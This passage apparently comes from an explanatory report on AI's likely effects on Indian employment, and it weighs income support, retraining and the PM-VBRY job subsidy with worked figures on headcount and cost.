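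Only the last two count as unemployed. The four who stopped looking are no longer in the labour force, so the unemployment rate is 2 out of 96, or 2.1%. But the group's total monthly pay has fallen 16%, from 1.8 million rupees to about 1.5 million.

Job losses among women may be especially hard to see in the data, because women who return to housework leave the labour force and are not counted as unemployed. Measuring AI's effects on Indian workers therefore requires following the same people's earnings over time, or at least tracking pay and hours as well as unemployment.

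Gupta and Singh also worry that lower incomes will reduce spending enough to slow the whole economy. In their example, 30% of 150 million workers in informal services and routine office jobs lose 15% of their income. If those 45 million people had earned 14,000 rupees a month, the middle of the paper's range for urban informal workers' households, they would lose about 1.1 trillion rupees a year. That is around 0.6% of consumer spending, based on the paper's figures for the size of the economy. The loss would hurt these families and their local shops, but it wouldn't by itself cause demand to collapse nationally.

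### Training, income support and job subsidies

Each view of the problem points towards different policies.

| If this view is right | Policies that follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work puts many workers at risk | Income support, job subsidies, perhaps slower automation | Costly if machines stay too expensive to replace Indian labour |
| AI reaches few Indian jobs | Wider access to education and to exposed jobs | Does little for clerks who lose work now |
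| AI changes more jobs than it ends | Training and access to AI tools | Trained workers may find too few openings |

Mishra recommends that India help disadvantaged graduates enter the occupations that gain from AI, and that it not slow AI down. This recommendation belongs in the second row.

NITI Aayog's roadmap for technology jobs, a companion to its roadmap on informal workers, is closest to the third. It proposes an India AI Talent Mission to teach AI in schools and universities, retrain the current workforce and attract AI specialists from abroad. In one of its examples, AI can do the tasks of a first-line support agent in Chennai, and he trains for more senior support work. This could help him, but there are usually fewer senior posts than junior ones, so it probably can't help all his colleagues.

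New AI jobs are also few compared with the number of exposed workers. The roadmap projects that demand for AI specialists will grow by about 400,000 between 2024 and 2026. Even if displaced workers filled all of those jobs, that would employ only about 2% of the 23 million people in the most exposed occupations.

NITI Aayog says that the choices India makes now will decide whether its technology workforce shrinks to 6 million or grows to 10 million by 2031. The assumptions behind the forecast suggest that much of this depends on foreign and domestic customers. The roadmap expects the industry's revenue to grow by 3–9% a year and the price per full-time worker by 5–8%. Headcount then changes each year by a factor of

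(1 + revenue growth) / (1 + growth in price per worker)

In the worst combination, the annual factor is 1.03 / 1.08, and the workforce falls from 7.75 million in 2023 to about 5.3 million after eight years. In the best, the factor is 1.09 / 1.05, and the workforce grows to 10.5 million. These results are close to the published scenarios. In this calculation, training creates jobs only if it brings in more business.

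For informal workers, NITI Aayog proposes a mission called Digital ShramSetu, which would use AI to offer short courses, voice-based services in local languages and faster payment for completed work. Faster payment could help a carpenter whose customers pay late, even if AI never threatens his job. NITI Aayog also sets a target of 80% social security coverage by 2035 and 100% by 2047, so some workers who lose their jobs in 2027 could still be uninsured for years.

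Gupta and Singh's first priority is direct income support for workers between jobs, funded partly by taxes on profits from AI and by compulsory contributions from firms that automate. The main difficulty is deciding which firms have automated. An Indian call centre that stops recruiting is harder to identify than one that dismisses 500 agents, and an American client that cancels its Indian contract and buys a chatbot would pay nothing. A levy on Indian firms alone could even help the foreign client's AI supplier win the business. General taxation would avoid this problem, but it would spread the cost to firms and people who had gained nothing from AI.

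### What the government has done

The government has mostly chosen to encourage hiring. In February 2026 its press office, PIB, described AI as an opportunity for India's labour market and emphasised rising demand for AI skills. The largest programme is a job subsidy, the Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana (PM-VBRY), which has a budget of 994 billion rupees for the two years to July 2027, according to PIB. That is more than a thousand times what the unemployment benefit paid out in its first five financial years, although this compares planned spending with actual spending.

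The Ministry of Labour and Employment told Parliament that PM-VBRY pays employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional job that lasts at least six months. A payment of 3,000 rupees covers a fifth of the wages of an operator earning 15,000 rupees a month, which makes hiring her more attractive compared with buying a machine. Angel One's *PM-VBRY Registers 60 Lakh First-Time Employees Since August 2025* (2026) reported that about 6 million first-time employees, including 1.8 million women, had enrolled by June 2026.

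Enrolments don't show how many jobs the subsidy created. If a growing firm would have added 80 workers anyway and adds 100 because of the subsidy, the government pays 3.6 million rupees a year at the full rate for 20 extra jobs. That is 180,000 rupees per job, as much as the operator's yearly wage. Some "first-time" employees may also have been doing the same job informally before their employer registered them. Registration benefits these workers without adding a job. The Standing Committee on Labour, Textiles and Skill Development has asked for an independent evaluation of how many jobs the scheme adds.

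Four new labour codes, which replaced 29 older laws, took effect in November 2025. They provide for a fund to retrain laid-off workers and a social security fund for informal workers. They also define gig and platform workers in law for the first time and let businesses with fewer than 10 employees join Employees' State Insurance voluntarily. The retraining fund could help a dismissed clerk, but not a shopkeeper who has lost customers or a graduate who has never been hired.

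Retraining has still not been proven to help displaced Indian workers find jobs they wouldn't have found otherwise. Official figures tend to count vacancies and enrolments rather than hires. The Directorate General of Employment (2025) reported that the national job portal had gathered more than 62 million vacancies by June 2025. NITI Aayog notes that 1.86 million undergraduates enrolled in virtual internships under a programme co-run with Microsoft, and that completion rates were low.

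A retraining scheme with more applicants than places could choose participants by lottery to provide better evidence. If 60% of the trainees had jobs a year later, compared with 55% of the applicants who missed out, the course would have raised employment by five percentage points. The organisers would also need to compare pay, since a former clerk doing casual building work would count as employed.
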